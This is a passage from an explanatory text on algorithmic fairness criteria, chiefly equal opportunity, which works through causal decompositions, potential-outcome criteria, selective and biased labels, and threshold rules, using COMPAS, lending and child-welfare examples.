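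Effects in real data can also offset one another. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) analyses deaths among about a million intensive-care patients in Australia. Indigenous patients were 0.4 percentage points more likely to die than others. They were 13.6 years younger on average, which contributed to a spurious effect of 1.8 points in their favour. Worse health and more urgent admissions produced an indirect effect of 2.7 points against them, and a direct effect of 0.5 points favoured them. In data from a Boston hospital, the three effects had the same directions, but African-American patients were 0.8 points less likely to die than white patients overall. These are gaps in outcomes, not in a classifier's errors, but they show that an overall gap can reveal little about the effects that produce it.

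*Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024) found a similar case in mortgage lending. One comparison of racial groups showed no overall gap, but a direct effect of 3% and a spurious effect of about −1.7%. The estimated effects do not add up exactly to the overall figure, so their sizes are approximate.

### Experiments with the three parts

Reducing a gap can make direct discrimination worse. Zhang and Bareinboim showed this with simulated data in which group 1 received fewer wrongful positive predictions overall, even though the direct effect worked against it. They trained one classifier for accuracy alone, one with half of its gap, and one with half of each of the three parts:

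| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap | Direct part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 90.4% | −0.476 | 0.381 |
| Gap halved | 90.4% | −0.238 | 0.620 |
| Each part halved | 90.1% | −0.238 | 0.191 |

In the first two rows, the indirect and spurious paths together contribute about −0.86. The second classifier reduced the gap by adding direct discrimination against group 1, which offset those contributions. A regulator who looked only at error rates would see an improvement. Halving each part produced the same gap with much less direct discrimination and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

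Zhang and Bareinboim then used the COMPAS data to predict reoffending while keeping the direct part below one percentage point. They assumed a graph in which race affects prior convictions, both affect reoffending, and demographic traits such as age are associated with race but not caused by it.

With race, demographic traits and convictions as features, an unconstrained classifier was 74.6% accurate and had a gap of 7.7 percentage points in wrongful high-risk predictions. Limiting the gap to one point reduced it to 0.5 points and lowered accuracy to 73.7%. Zhang and Bareinboim could not estimate the direct part for either classifier, because the calculation compares people with the same outcome and convictions influence that outcome. No set of recorded variables can block the resulting path between the two.

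They therefore removed convictions from the features, which made the direct part estimable:

| Classifier without convictions | Size of the direct part |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 6.6 points |
| Gap limited to one point | 1.5 points |
| Direct part limited to one point | 0.1 points |

The last of these classifiers was 72.1% accurate, 2.5 points less than the unconstrained one that used convictions. The COMPAS evidence is weaker than the simulation evidence because limiting the overall gap already removed most of the direct part and missed the target by only half a point. Zhang and Bareinboim also had to discard a useful feature to measure what they wanted to control.

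Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, split the gap in overall acceptance rates in the same way, and treat which paths are acceptable as a separate legal and social question. American law may allow an employer or lender to use a feature associated with race if the business needs it. Plečko and Bareinboim propose that the effect on predictions should be zero along an unjustified path and should match the effect on the real outcome along a justified one. If a lender may use income, for example, income should affect its predictions only as much as it affects repayment.

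### The graph may be wrong

All of these calculations depend on a causal graph, and a missing variable can change what they mean. Plečko and colleagues doubt that being Indigenous itself protects patients in intensive care, although their direct effect might suggest it. Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for medical reasons. The researchers think that poor access to ordinary health care sends them there with conditions that a doctor could have treated earlier, so the average case is less severe. The graph had no variable for access to care, so the influence of access appeared as a direct effect of being Indigenous.

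Researchers can try to learn the graph from data, but data rarely single out one graph. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs without cycles (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*), and many of these fit the same observations. For example, a chain and a fork with the same middle variable imply the same independence.

Different algorithms can also produce different causal graphs from the same data. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard algorithms to the Adult income data. In the first graph, sex affected income both directly and through variables such as marital status and working hours. The second graph was much sparser, with a direct arrow from sex to income but no path from race to income. The third algorithm could not determine the direction of enough arrows to confirm any effect of sex or race.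 Zanna and colleagues argue that auditors should be free to report a causal question as "unresolved". They also warn against concluding that race has no effect because one method found no path from it.

The choice of graph can even reverse an estimated effect. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) used records of 299 heart-failure patients to study the effect of gender on death. With a graph drawn with a medical expert, the direct effect was −6.9% and the indirect effect −4.5%. With a graph learned from the data, they were +3.2% and +5.0%. The standard deviations under the expert's graph were above 39%, so neither graph gives good evidence of a direct effect. The small sample may explain the change of sign, but the graphs also differed in which features gender affects. In the learned graph, gender affects only one feature,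 a measure of how well the heart pumps.

This is a serious objection to presenting the three parts as measurements. But the purely statistical test avoids the uncertainty only by leaving out causes, so an auditor who wants to know whether a lender discriminates directly still needs a causal graph. The auditor should also check whether reasonable changes to the graph would change the answer.

### Bounds instead of single numbers

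When the data and assumptions do not determine a causal quantity, they may still limit it to a range. Finding that range is called partial identification. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) describe it for an auditor who sees only groups, outcomes and decisions. One quantity they consider is the share of people whose decision would change if their group were different, which is zero if the decisions are counterfactually fair.

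For example, suppose a lender accepts 60% of repayers in each group, group membership does not affect who repays, and the two groups' repayers are otherwise alike. Then 60% of all repayers would get a loan as members of group 0, and 60% would get one as members of group 1. If these are the same people, group membership affects nobody's decision. At the other extreme, 40% of repayers would get a loan only as members of group 0, and another 40% only as members of group 1. Group membership could therefore affect the decision for anywhere from 0% to 80% of repayers.

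If the rates were 60% and 40%, the range would be 20% to 100%. A gap guarantees that group membership affects some repayers, but equal rates do not show whether it affects any. Equal rates would mean that it affected none of them if belonging to group 1 could never help a repayer, but the savings club violates that assumption.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) calculates ranges for the effects when the graph is only partly known and may contain hidden common causes. The method finds the graphs that fit the data and discards those that contradict background knowledge. For each remaining graph, it samples many causal models that could have produced the data and calculates the effect in each. The result is the range that contains 95% of the sampled values. In a simulation with 50,000 observations, the ranges for all three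 effects contained the true values.

On COMPAS, some ranges were more useful than others. African-American defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. Rho and colleagues put the spurious part at 23.5 to 27.7 points, and the direct and indirect parts at exactly zero. The direct effect of being over 30 instead of under 30 was between −23.5 and +0.1 points, so it probably lowered the score, but by an unknown amount. The indirect effect of being male was between −5.8 and +17.4 points, so even its direction is unknown.

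The values for race are zero because the graph contained no directed path from race to the score. The method can combine several graphs, but Rho and colleagues used only one for each attribute, and they warn that another algorithm might have produced a different one. The 2018 graph for the same dataset has an arrow from race to prior convictions. Under the 2025 graph, the COMPAS score is counterfactually fair with respect to race, despite the gap of 25 points. Rho and colleagues caution that this does not rule out discrimination, because an algorithm could infer where people live and use that to discriminate against African-American defendants.

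Valério and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same dataset. They trained three classifiers that did not read race and averaged the results over hundreds of plausible graphs. Depending on the classifier, between 27% and 42% of white defendants with a favourable prediction would have received an unfavourable one had they been African-American. The ranges around these figures were narrow. The two studies examined different predictions and made different assumptions. Unlike Rho and colleagues, who allowed hidden common causes, Valério and colleagues ruled out hidden variables and placed race at the start of the causal order, so they had to attribute more of the association between race and convictions to race itself.

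A narrow range can therefore reflect a strong assumption. In simulated data, Valério and colleagues found that 58% of a logistic regression's negative predictions (range 50% to 67%) would have turned positive in the other group. When they ruled out one arrow in the causal graph, from the group to a feature, the figure fell to 0.4% (range 0% to 7%). Either analysis on its own would have looked conclusive.

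Researchers have only recently begun to address uncertainty about the graph itself. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (2025) notes that most earlier work on bounds assumed a known graph and focused on hidden common causes. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses a partly known graph to train a predictor. Its method groups variables into clusters, which requires fewer independence tests, and penalises the largest violation of a causal fairness criterion among the adjustments that the graph allows.

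The COMPAS ranges are for the gap in scores, not the gap in wrongful high-risk ratings, so they do not directly test equal opportunity. But Rho and colleagues designed their method for any counterfactual quantity on categorical data, so an auditor could use it to bound the direct part of an error-rate gap for a classifier that uses prior convictions. Zhang and Bareinboim could not estimate that part in 2018.

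## When the decision affects the outcome or the labels are wrong

Every test of equal opportunity uses records of who was qualified, and a decision can change those records. If a school gives a struggling student a tutor and she passes, the data show her as someone who did not need one, and knowing why the groups differ does not correct that error.

Counterfactual fairness concerns how a decision would change if the person belonged to the other group. A second family of causal criteria holds the group fixed and compares what would happen to the person under each possible decision. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, argue that this second comparison is better when the decision is whether to offer help. For example, a girl may be likely to fail because her parents and teachers supported her less than they would have supported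 a boy. She needs a tutor now, even if she might not have needed one as a boy.

### Four types of arrestee

Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, consider a judge who must release or detain people before trial. Release is the favourable decision, and an arrestee is qualified (Y = 1) if they commit no new crime before the case ends. Each arrestee has two potential outcomes, Y(released) and Y(detained), and the court observes only one. The two outcomes together define four types of arrestee. The counts below are Imai and Jiang's, except for the last column, which is invented.

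| Type | If released | If detained | Group 0, released | Group 1, released by first judge | Group 1, released by second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No crime | No crime | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 150 (80%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Preventable | Crime | No crime | 80 of 160 (50%) | 70 of 140 (50%) | 120 of 140 (86%) |
| Backlash | No crime | Crime | 20 of 40 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
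| Dangerous | Crime | Crime | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |

Principal fairness requires the same release rate in both groups for each type:

Ŷ ⊥ A | Y(released), Y(detained)

The first judge satisfies this in all four rows. The second judge treats group 0 the same way the first does but violates it in two rows.

Equal opportunity's only condition concerns the people who in fact committed no new crime. They include everyone of the safe type, the preventable people whom the judge detained, and the backlash people whom the judge released. In group 0, the judge released 180 of these 300 people, a true-positive rate of 60%. In group 1, the first judge released 150 of 250 and the second released 120 of 200, so both rates are also 60%.

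The second judge therefore satisfies equal opportunity while detaining twice as large a share of safe people in group 1 as in group 0. This is possible because the judge released 50 more preventable people, who then committed crimes and so no longer counted as qualified. The rate among those who did count stayed at 60%. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (Blandin and Kash, 2021) calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

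If the decision cannot change the outcome, the preventable and backlash rows are empty. The observed outcome then reveals each person's type, so equal opportunity is the same as principal fairness for the safe row, and equalised odds is the same as principal fairness for both remaining rows. If the decision can change the outcome, principal fairness can hold without the corresponding observed-outcome criterion, or the reverse. The first judge satisfies principal fairness but not equalised odds, because among people who committed a crime, 50% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 had been released.

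Imai and Jiang prove that principal fairness implies equalised odds, demographic parity and calibration if each of the four types is as common in one group as in the other. If detention also never causes a crime, principal fairness is equivalent to those three criteria taken together. Imai and Jiang expect the first condition to fail in many applications, because racial discrimination affects people's circumstances, which in turn affect their risk of offending.

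Coston and colleagues' criterion, counterfactual equalised odds, uses only one of the two potential outcomes. It compares people who would have the same outcome if the decision-maker did nothing:

Ŷ ⊥ A | Y(no intervention)

For the judge, doing nothing means release. The criterion therefore puts the safe and backlash types together, since neither would commit a crime if released. The first judge releases 75% of these people in group 0 but 71% in group 1, which violates counterfactual equalised odds. The rates differ because group 1 has more backlash people, whom the judge releases less often than safe people.

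The two criteria would agree if nobody could commit a crime in detention, but Imai and Jiang found such crimes in real data. The choice between the criteria depends on whether the effect of the intervention should matter. A child-welfare agency has to investigate whenever a child is in danger, regardless of how likely the investigation is to help, so the relevant quantity is the risk without intervention. In college admissions, how a place would affect each applicant also matters.

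### When help hides the need for it

*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) shows how earlier help can distort equal opportunity, using the example of a school district whose model flags students who need a tutor. Assigning a tutor is the favourable decision, and the qualified students are those who would fail without one. The counts below apply the paper's rates to 500 students in each group and assume that a tutor always prevents failure.

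| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail without a tutor | 200 | 100 |
| Had a tutor and passed because of it | 120 | 40 |
| Failed | 80 | 60 |
| Flagged, of those who failed | 64 (80%) | 48 (80%) |
| Flagged, of those who passed because of a tutor | 12 (10%) | 4 (10%) |
| Flagged, of all who would fail without a tutor | 76 (38%) | 52 (52%) |

An auditor who compares the flags with the exam results finds a true-positive rate of 80% in both groups. In each group, the model also flags 10% of the students who passed, so even equalised odds holds. But the counterfactual true-positive rate, the share flagged among students who would fail without help, is 38% in group 0 and 52% in group 1.

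The district used to give tutors to 60% of the students in group 0 who needed one, and to 40% in group 1. If it now gives tutors only to flagged students, those shares become 38% and 52%, and group 0 loses help because its earlier tutoring worked. If tutoring prevented only half of failures, the counterfactual rates would be 59% and 66%, so the gap shrinks as tutoring becomes less effective.

The same distortion can make a fair model look unfair. Coston and colleagues imagine tutoring sessions that clash with girls' sports practice, so that only boys attend. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will appear to have a higher false-positive rate for boys, because some of the boys it flagged passed with tutoring.

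The size of the distortion follows from a short formula. Let h be the share of students in need whom a tutor rescued, and g the share of those rescued students whom the model flags. If tutoring never causes anyone to fail, then

counterfactual TPR = TPR − h (TPR − g)

In group 0 this is 80% − 0.6 × 70%, or 38%, and in group 1 it is 80% − 0.4 × 70%, or 52%. If the observed rates are equal, the counterfactual rates are equal only when h (TPR − g) is the same in both groups.

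Coston and colleagues prove a general version, which covers both halves of equalised odds and allows for help that backfires. If equalised odds holds for the observed outcomes, it also holds for the potential outcomes if and only if a "balance condition" does. Roughly, any difference between the groups in how the people who received help contribute to the observed rates must exactly offset the difference among those who did not. The condition holds if all of the following are true:

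- The groups have the same rate of bad outcomes, both as recorded and as they would have been without help.
- Among people with the same flag and the same need, both groups received help at the same rate.
- Group membership is unrelated to the combination of who received help, whom the model flags and how people would do with help.

This is unlikely in practice. The last requirement alone rules out any difference between the groups in how many people the model flags. Coston and colleagues point to research suggesting that child-welfare agencies and courts intervene more often for some races than others at the same level of risk, which would violate the second requirement. If the requirements fail, the balance condition can still hold through an exact cancellation, but there is no reason to expect one in this setting.

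Adjusting a model to equalise the observed rates can create a gap in the counterfactual rates. Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 people, of whom 71% of group 1 but only 40% of group 0 received help that cut the risk of a bad outcome by 90%. Before any adjustment, people who needed help had an average risk score of 0.50 in both groups. When need was judged by recorded outcomes instead, the averages were 0.42 and 0.44. Post-processing closed that small gap, but it lowered the average score of people in need to 0.42 in group 1 and 0.36 in group 0, so the group that had received less help would now find it harder to get help.

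Training on recorded outcomes can also make a model miss people whom help has protected. Coston and colleagues used more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to predict which families would be reported again within six months. They trained one model on all the cases and another only on those the county had not investigated. If each model had flagged half of all calls, the first would have caught just over half of the children whom the county later removed from their homes, and the second would have caught 73%.

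### Post-processing for potential outcomes

Mishler and colleagues adapted the 2016 post-processing method to counterfactual rates. They start with an existing rating of high or low risk and change some ratings at random, with a separate probability for each combination of group and original rating. A linear program chooses the four probabilities to minimize the expected loss from errors while keeping the gaps between groups in both counterfactual error rates within a tolerance. If the user sets a tolerance only for errors on qualified people, this gives a counterfactual version of equal opportunity.

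The method has to estimate what would have happened without the intervention to people who did receive it. Let D be 1 for those people and 0 for everyone else. One model predicts μ, the probability that Y = 1 without the intervention, and another predicts π, the probability of receiving it. The estimate for each person is

μ + (Y − μ)(1 − D)/(1 − π)

For someone who received the intervention, the second term is zero and the estimate is the prediction. For anyone else, the second term corrects the prediction by its error. This correction gets more weight if the person was likely to receive the intervention, because they represent similar people who did. When researchers average these estimates, the remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two moderately good models can give an accurate average.

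This works under three assumptions. One person's decision must not affect another person's outcome. Everyone must have had some chance of not receiving the intervention. And the recorded features must include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, which no one can check from the data.

Mishler and colleagues tried the method on COMPAS ratings for 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with a tolerance of five percentage points. They counted anyone who left jail within three days of arrest as released. The first two rows below show what share of the defendants who would not reoffend if released were rated low-risk. This is the counterfactual true-positive rate when release is the favourable decision.

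| | Original rating | After post-processing |
|---|---|---|
| African-American defendants | 57% | 61% |
| White defendants | 76% | 58% |
| Share of all ratings that were wrong | 36% | 39% |

The method cut the gap from 19 points to 3 while changing only 9% of the ratings. But most of the improvement came from treating white defendants more harshly. The method raised 23% of their low-risk ratings to high risk, and lowered 9% of African-American defendants' high-risk ratings. Mishler and colleagues present these figures as an illustration of the method, because they had only sex, age, prior crimes and the severity of the charge to explain who was released.

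The method was less useful on the child-welfare data. When missing a child at risk was weighted more than twice as heavily as a needless investigation, the best rule within the tolerance was to flag every call. When a needless investigation was weighted more than one and a half times as heavily as a missed child, the method flagged almost none. Both rules have equal error rates across groups, but they are useless for deciding which calls to investigate.

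### What nobody can observe

Principal fairness is harder to measure because it depends on both potential outcomes of the same person. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) proves that, in general, neither observational nor experimental data are enough to determine whether a decision satisfies it.

For example, suppose a court released half of group 0 in the judge's table at random and detained the rest. It would learn that 48% of the group commit no crime if released and that 72% commit none if detained. The true number of safe people is 200 out of 500, but those two percentages fit any number from 100 to 240, with matching changes in the other three types. Without knowing how many safe people there are, the court cannot calculate what share of them a judge released.

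Imai and Jiang avoid the problem by assuming that detention never causes a crime, which removes the backlash type. They can then estimate the release rate for each remaining type if they have complete data on what influenced the judge. The assumption would be wrong in this example, so the court would count 240 safe people in group 0 instead of 200. Plečko and Bareinboim doubt the equivalent assumption for surgery, because surgery sometimes kills patients who would otherwise have lived.

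They also argue that a reasonable policy can violate principal fairness. In their example, surgeons know only how ill each patient is. At any given severity, surgery saves the same share of men and women, and the surgeons operate on everyone above a certain severity. Among the patients whom surgery would save, 7/8 of the men get it but only half of the women, because the men are more severely ill on average. The surgeons could not have identified the other women, since nothing they can observe distinguishes those women from patients whom surgery would not save.

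Plečko and Bareinboim instead propose "benefit fairness", which requires people with the same expected benefit to have the same chance of treatment, whatever their group. The surgeons satisfy this, although they operate on 75% of men and 25% of women. If the women are less ill only because regular screening finds their cancer earlier, the hospital may consider that difference unfair. Plečko and Bareinboim provide a way to remove this difference from the expected benefit.

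Blandin and Kash keep the form of equal opportunity but count a person as qualified if some available decision would have a good result for both that person and the decision-maker. An arrestee wants to go free and the judge wants no new crime, so the qualified people are those who would commit no crime if released. These are the safe and backlash types, and they count as qualified whichever decision the judge made. The second judge released 57% of them in group 1 and 75% in group 0, so a self-fulfilling prophecy no longer lets that judge satisfy equal opportunity.

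In this example, their criterion is the same as the true-positive half of counterfactual equalised odds, so a court could estimate it with Mishler and colleagues' method, without knowing both potential outcomes for anyone. It is therefore more practical than principal fairness, but it treats the safe and backlash types alike, so the first judge fails as well, with rates of 71% and 75%. Someone also has to decide what counts as a good result for each side. For a loan, that could be a profit for the lender and no default for the borrower.

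### Outcomes recorded only for accepted people

A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that an audit limited to accepted applicants will always find equal opportunity satisfied. Everyone in the data got a loan, so the true-positive rate is 100% in every group.

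A lender can instead use a model to predict which refused applicants would have repaid, and count those predictions as if they were real outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in the predictions change the result:

measured TPR = true TPR × (1 − r e / m)

Here r is the share of the group that the lender refused, and m is the share of the group that counts as qualified when predictions are used for the unknown repayment outcomes of refused applicants. The error, e, is the predicted share of repayers among refused applicants minus the true share.

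For example, the lender with a threshold of 650 accepted 60% of repayers in group 0 but only 16 of 40 (40%) in group 1. The 78 people it refused in group 1 included 24 who would have repaid. If its model predicts that only 11 of them would have repaid, the lender will think it accepted 16 of 27 repayers, or 59%. If its predictions for group 0 are accurate, it will estimate the gap at one point instead of 20. A lender that underrates a group will tend to make this mistake, since it refuses too many people in that group and then assumes they would have defaulted.

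Valdrighi and colleagues use past borrowers to estimate the error on refused applicants, giving more weight to borrowers who resemble those applicants. This requires that anyone the lender might now refuse had some chance of getting a loan before. A lender with a fixed threshold doesn't meet that condition, so it would occasionally have to lend to people below the threshold to learn whether they repay.

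### Biased labels

Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. A bank might have recorded some late payers in one group as defaulters while giving similar customers in the other group more time. Blum and Stangl proved that requiring equal opportunity can restore the accuracy that a model loses by training on such data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) extends their theorem.

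For example, suppose group 0 has 700 applicants and group 1 has 300. Half of each group has a good credit file and half has a bad one. In both groups, 80% of people with good files repay, and 20% of those with bad files do. The most accurate rule accepts only the applicants with good files and makes 200 mistakes. Now suppose the records wrongly list a random half of group 1's repayers as defaulters. Only 40% of that group's good files then appear to repay, so a lender that trusts the records refuses the whole group. The lender believes it makes 215 mistakes, but it actually makes 290.

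Equal opportunity rules this out, because the lender would accept 80% of recorded repayers in group 0 and none in group 1. According to the records, the rule with equal rates that makes the fewest mistakes, 245, accepts the good files in both groups. This rule is in fact the best one, and the lender found it without knowing that the records were wrong.

It works because the wrong labels leave the true-positive rate unchanged. The people whom the records still list as repayers are a random sample of all the repayers in group 1, so the lender accepts the same share of them. The theorem also allows for records that omit some people. In the disadvantaged group, let β₊ be the share of qualified people who remain in the data, β₋ the share of unqualified people who remain, and ν the share of the remaining qualified people whom the records list as unqualified. Let w be the group's share of all applicants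 before any go missing, and δ the share of people whose outcome differs from what the best rule predicts, which is 20% in the example. Equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

(1 − w)(1 − 2δ) + w [(1 − δ)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − δβ₋] > 0

(1 − w)(1 − 2δ) + w [(1 − δ)β₋ − δ(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The first inequality means that the records list more repayers than defaulters among the applicants the best rule accepts, and the second means that they list more defaulters than repayers among those it refuses. Sharma and Deshpande prove that in Blum and Stangl's setting both conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. In the example, the first condition fails once group 1 makes up more than three-quarters of applicants. The lender then has so many wrong labels that refusing everybody appears to equalise the rates with the fewest errors.

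The theorem also assumes that the best rule on correct data already treats the groups equally, and that both groups have the same base rate. Sharma and Deshpande relax other assumptions, letting the unpredictability of outcomes vary between people, up to a limit, and extending the result to any data for which the best available rule is both fair and robust. But if the best rule on correct data violates equal opportunity, imposing that constraint on biased data cannot recover the rule.

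The direction of the recording errors matters too. If the records list some defaulters as repayers, the measured true-positive rate becomes a mixture:

measured TPR = (share of recorded repayers who really repaid) × TPR + (share who really defaulted) × FPR

For the earlier bank that recorded half of group 1's defaulters as having repaid, this gives 0.75 × 67% + 0.25 × 25%, or 56%. Enforcing equal opportunity on those records would have created a gap where none existed. Equal opportunity can also fail if the errors are not random. For example, if the bank mislabels mainly the repayers with good files, the recorded repayers are no longer typical of all repayers.

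### How loans change later scores

Even with correct labels, a lender's decision can affect the scores it uses next time. Liu and colleagues (2018) modeled borrowers who gain 75 points by repaying and lose 150 by defaulting, and showed that equal opportunity can lower a group's average score. Their "outcome curve" plots the average change in a group's score against the share of the group that gets loans. The curve rises as long as each additional borrower is more than two-thirds likely to repay, then falls, and can drop below zero.

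Under equal opportunity, the target true-positive rate determines where both groups are on their curves. For the original 200 applicants, with lots where needed, the average changes are:

| Target TPR | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +14 | +3 |
| 48% | +17 | 0 |
| 60% | +21 | −4.5 |
| 80% | +18 | −12 |
| 90% | +16.5 | −36 |

Any target above 48% lowers the average score in group 1, while group 0 gains at every target in the table. A lender that loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would choose a target of 80%. Without the requirement, it would lend in group 1 only to people who score 700, which would raise the group's average. The requirement doesn't limit the target, but a regulator could prevent the harm by capping it.

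Liu and colleagues studied a single round of lending with known outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 10,000 steps in which the lender learns only about the people it accepts. Scores run from 1 to 10, and they rise one point after a repaid loan and fall one point after a default. Three fairness methods that measured equal opportunity only among accepted applicants left true equal-opportunity gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points, compared with 38 for a lender that ignored fairness.

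Their own method predicts the missing outcomes and rewards the lender for accepting some applicants it is unsure about. It kept the gap to 5 points or less, about the same as the gap for a method that could see every outcome. The lender's funds, which started at 1,000, averaged 1,246 with this method and about 1,625 with the other methods that could not see every outcome. Some of that difference is money lost on loans to people who default.

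## When no threshold attains equal opportunity

A lender with a continuous score and a separate threshold for each group can always equalise true-positive rates because, for any target rate, each group has a threshold that achieves it. This holds for any number of groups, as long as no sizeable share of a group's qualified people have the same score. Hardt and colleagues note that accepting everyone or refusing everyone also satisfies equal opportunity, whatever the score.

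For example, suppose repayers' scores follow N(60, 10²) in group 0 and N(55, 20²) in group 1, so group 1's scores are lower on average and more spread out. Thresholds of 60 for group 0 and 55 for group 1 accept half of the repayers in each group, and thresholds of 51.6 and 38.2 accept 80%.

If there is no limit on how many people the lender may accept, equal opportunity is unattainable only under some other restriction. The lender may have to use one threshold for everyone, its score may take only a few values, or its rule may have to do better than a constant decision such as refusing everybody.

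### One threshold for everyone

A common threshold t gives the two groups in the example these true-positive rates, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z:

TPR₀(t) = 1 − Φ((t − 60)/10)

TPR₁(t) = 1 − Φ((t − 55)/20)

The rates are equal only if (t − 60)/10 = (t − 55)/20, which gives t = 65.

| Common threshold | TPR, group 0 | TPR, group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 60% |
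| 60 | 50% | 40% |
| 65 | 31% | 31% |
| 70 | 16% | 23% |

Thresholds below 65 favour group 0, and those above 65 favour group 1. A lender that wants equal rates must therefore set the threshold at 65 and refuse 69% of repayers, even if a lower threshold would be more profitable. If it tolerated a gap of up to five percentage points, it could choose any threshold from about 62.4 to 68.3.

If repayers' scores in the two groups follow bell curves with the same spread but different averages, no threshold accepts the same share of repayers from both. With N(60, 10²) for group 0 and N(55, 10²) for group 1, the condition becomes t − 60 = t − 55, which has no solution, and every threshold accepts a larger share of group 0's repayers. Allowing a gap of five percentage points helps only if the threshold is above 74.3, where the lender accepts less than 8% of repayers in either group, or below 40.7,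 where it accepts more than 92%. If defaulters' scores follow N(45, 10²), as in the earlier bell-curve example, a threshold of 40.7 also accepts two-thirds of the defaulters.

### The infra-marginality argument

Some researchers think the lender should keep the common threshold and accept the gap. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that a decision-maker treats people equally when it holds them all to the same standard of risk, and that error rates are a poor test of this.

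Their argument concerns thresholds on the true probability of the outcome. In the following invented example, the lender knows each applicant's chance of repaying:

| Chance of repaying | Applicants, group 0 | Applicants, group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 20 |
| 60% | 20 | 40 |
| 30% | 20 | 40 |

If the lender accepts everyone with a chance of repaying above 50%, it accepts 66 of the 72 repayers in group 0 (92%) and 42 of the 54 in group 1 (78%). The gap is 14 percentage points, even though applicants with the same chance always get the same decision. More of group 0's repayers have chances far above the threshold, which raises the group's rate.

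If the lender discriminates against group 0 by requiring a 70% chance of repayment from its members, the true-positive rate in that group falls to 54 of 72, or 75%. The gap between the groups' true-positive rates then shrinks to three percentage points, so an auditor who looked only at those rates would prefer the discriminatory rule.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether the lender applies one standard depends on how it treats applicants who only just pass or only just fail. A true-positive rate averages over all applicants who would repay, including those whom any sensible rule would accept. The average risk in a group is its base rate, so two groups with different base rates must have different distributions of risk. A common threshold will therefore usually produce different error rates.

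Corbett-Davies and Goel apply the argument to the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida. Release is again the favourable decision, and the qualified people are those who would not commit a violent crime. Equalising what the paper calls false-positive rates is therefore the same as equal opportunity. Police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel assume society would detain four people to prevent one additional violent crime, which makes 25% the best threshold for detention.

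The least harmful way to equalise the rates would set the thresholds at 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper gives these figures with the groups reversed, but the rest of its argument requires this order.) Judges would then detain white defendants with a risk of 20%, which does more harm than good by the assumed standard, and release black defendants with a risk of 30%. Most violent crime involves people who know each other, so the victims of those released would come largely from black communities. Both groups could therefore be better off without the requirement.

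The same data weaken the claim that equal opportunity rewards better prediction, because they show that worse predictions can also equalize the rates. The area under the ROC curve is 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so poor information about black defendants does not explain the gap. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately worsened the predictions for black defendants by merging low-risk and high-risk people and assigning them all the average risk of those merged. The average risk of all black defendants is below 25%, so merging more people moved more of them under the detention threshold. The rates became equal when the area fell to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

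A change in who enters the data can have a similar effect. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start pursuing minor drug offences, mostly by black people, and that judges release all the new defendants because their risk of violence is low. If judges had been releasing 70 of 100 black defendants who would not reoffend, and 50 more join them, the true-positive rate rises from 70% to 80% even though the policy hurts the group.

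### How far the argument reaches

A common threshold applies the same standard to everyone only if the lender knows the true probabilities. Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, defend the common threshold but set two conditions. The outcome must be objective, such as whether a search finds a weapon, and the data must come from a representative sample of the population. Lending records fail the second condition because of selective labels.

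Biswas and colleagues measure how far a classifier departs from a common standard:

η = E |C(x) − f*(x)|

Here C(x) is the classifier's decision on a person with features x, f*(x) is the decision that a common threshold on the true probability would give, and η is the share of people for whom the two differ. In the earlier bell-curve example, moving from a common 50% standard to equal opportunity changes about 30 of 200 decisions, so η is about 15%, but it adds only about four mistakes. Most of the changed decisions are for people near the threshold, where the lender is nearly as likely to be wrong either way.

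Biswas and colleagues prove that η and the error rate can differ by at most an amount that depends on the population, not the classifier. An accurate classifier therefore stays fairly close to the common standard when outcomes are predictable. In their experiments on income and medical-expense data, stronger group constraints such as demographic parity raised η. They had to treat the predictions of a model with all the features as if they were the truth, which shows how hard their first requirement is to meet.

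The choice of features matters as much as the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to discriminate against black applicants and bases its risk estimates on postal code alone. Within each postal code, black and white applicants default equally often, so the estimates are calibrated. The bank applies one threshold to everyone but still refuses nearly all black applicants, including many it would have accepted had it looked at their finances. An auditor could detect this discrimination by comparing true-positive rates, but not by checking that the bank uses one threshold.

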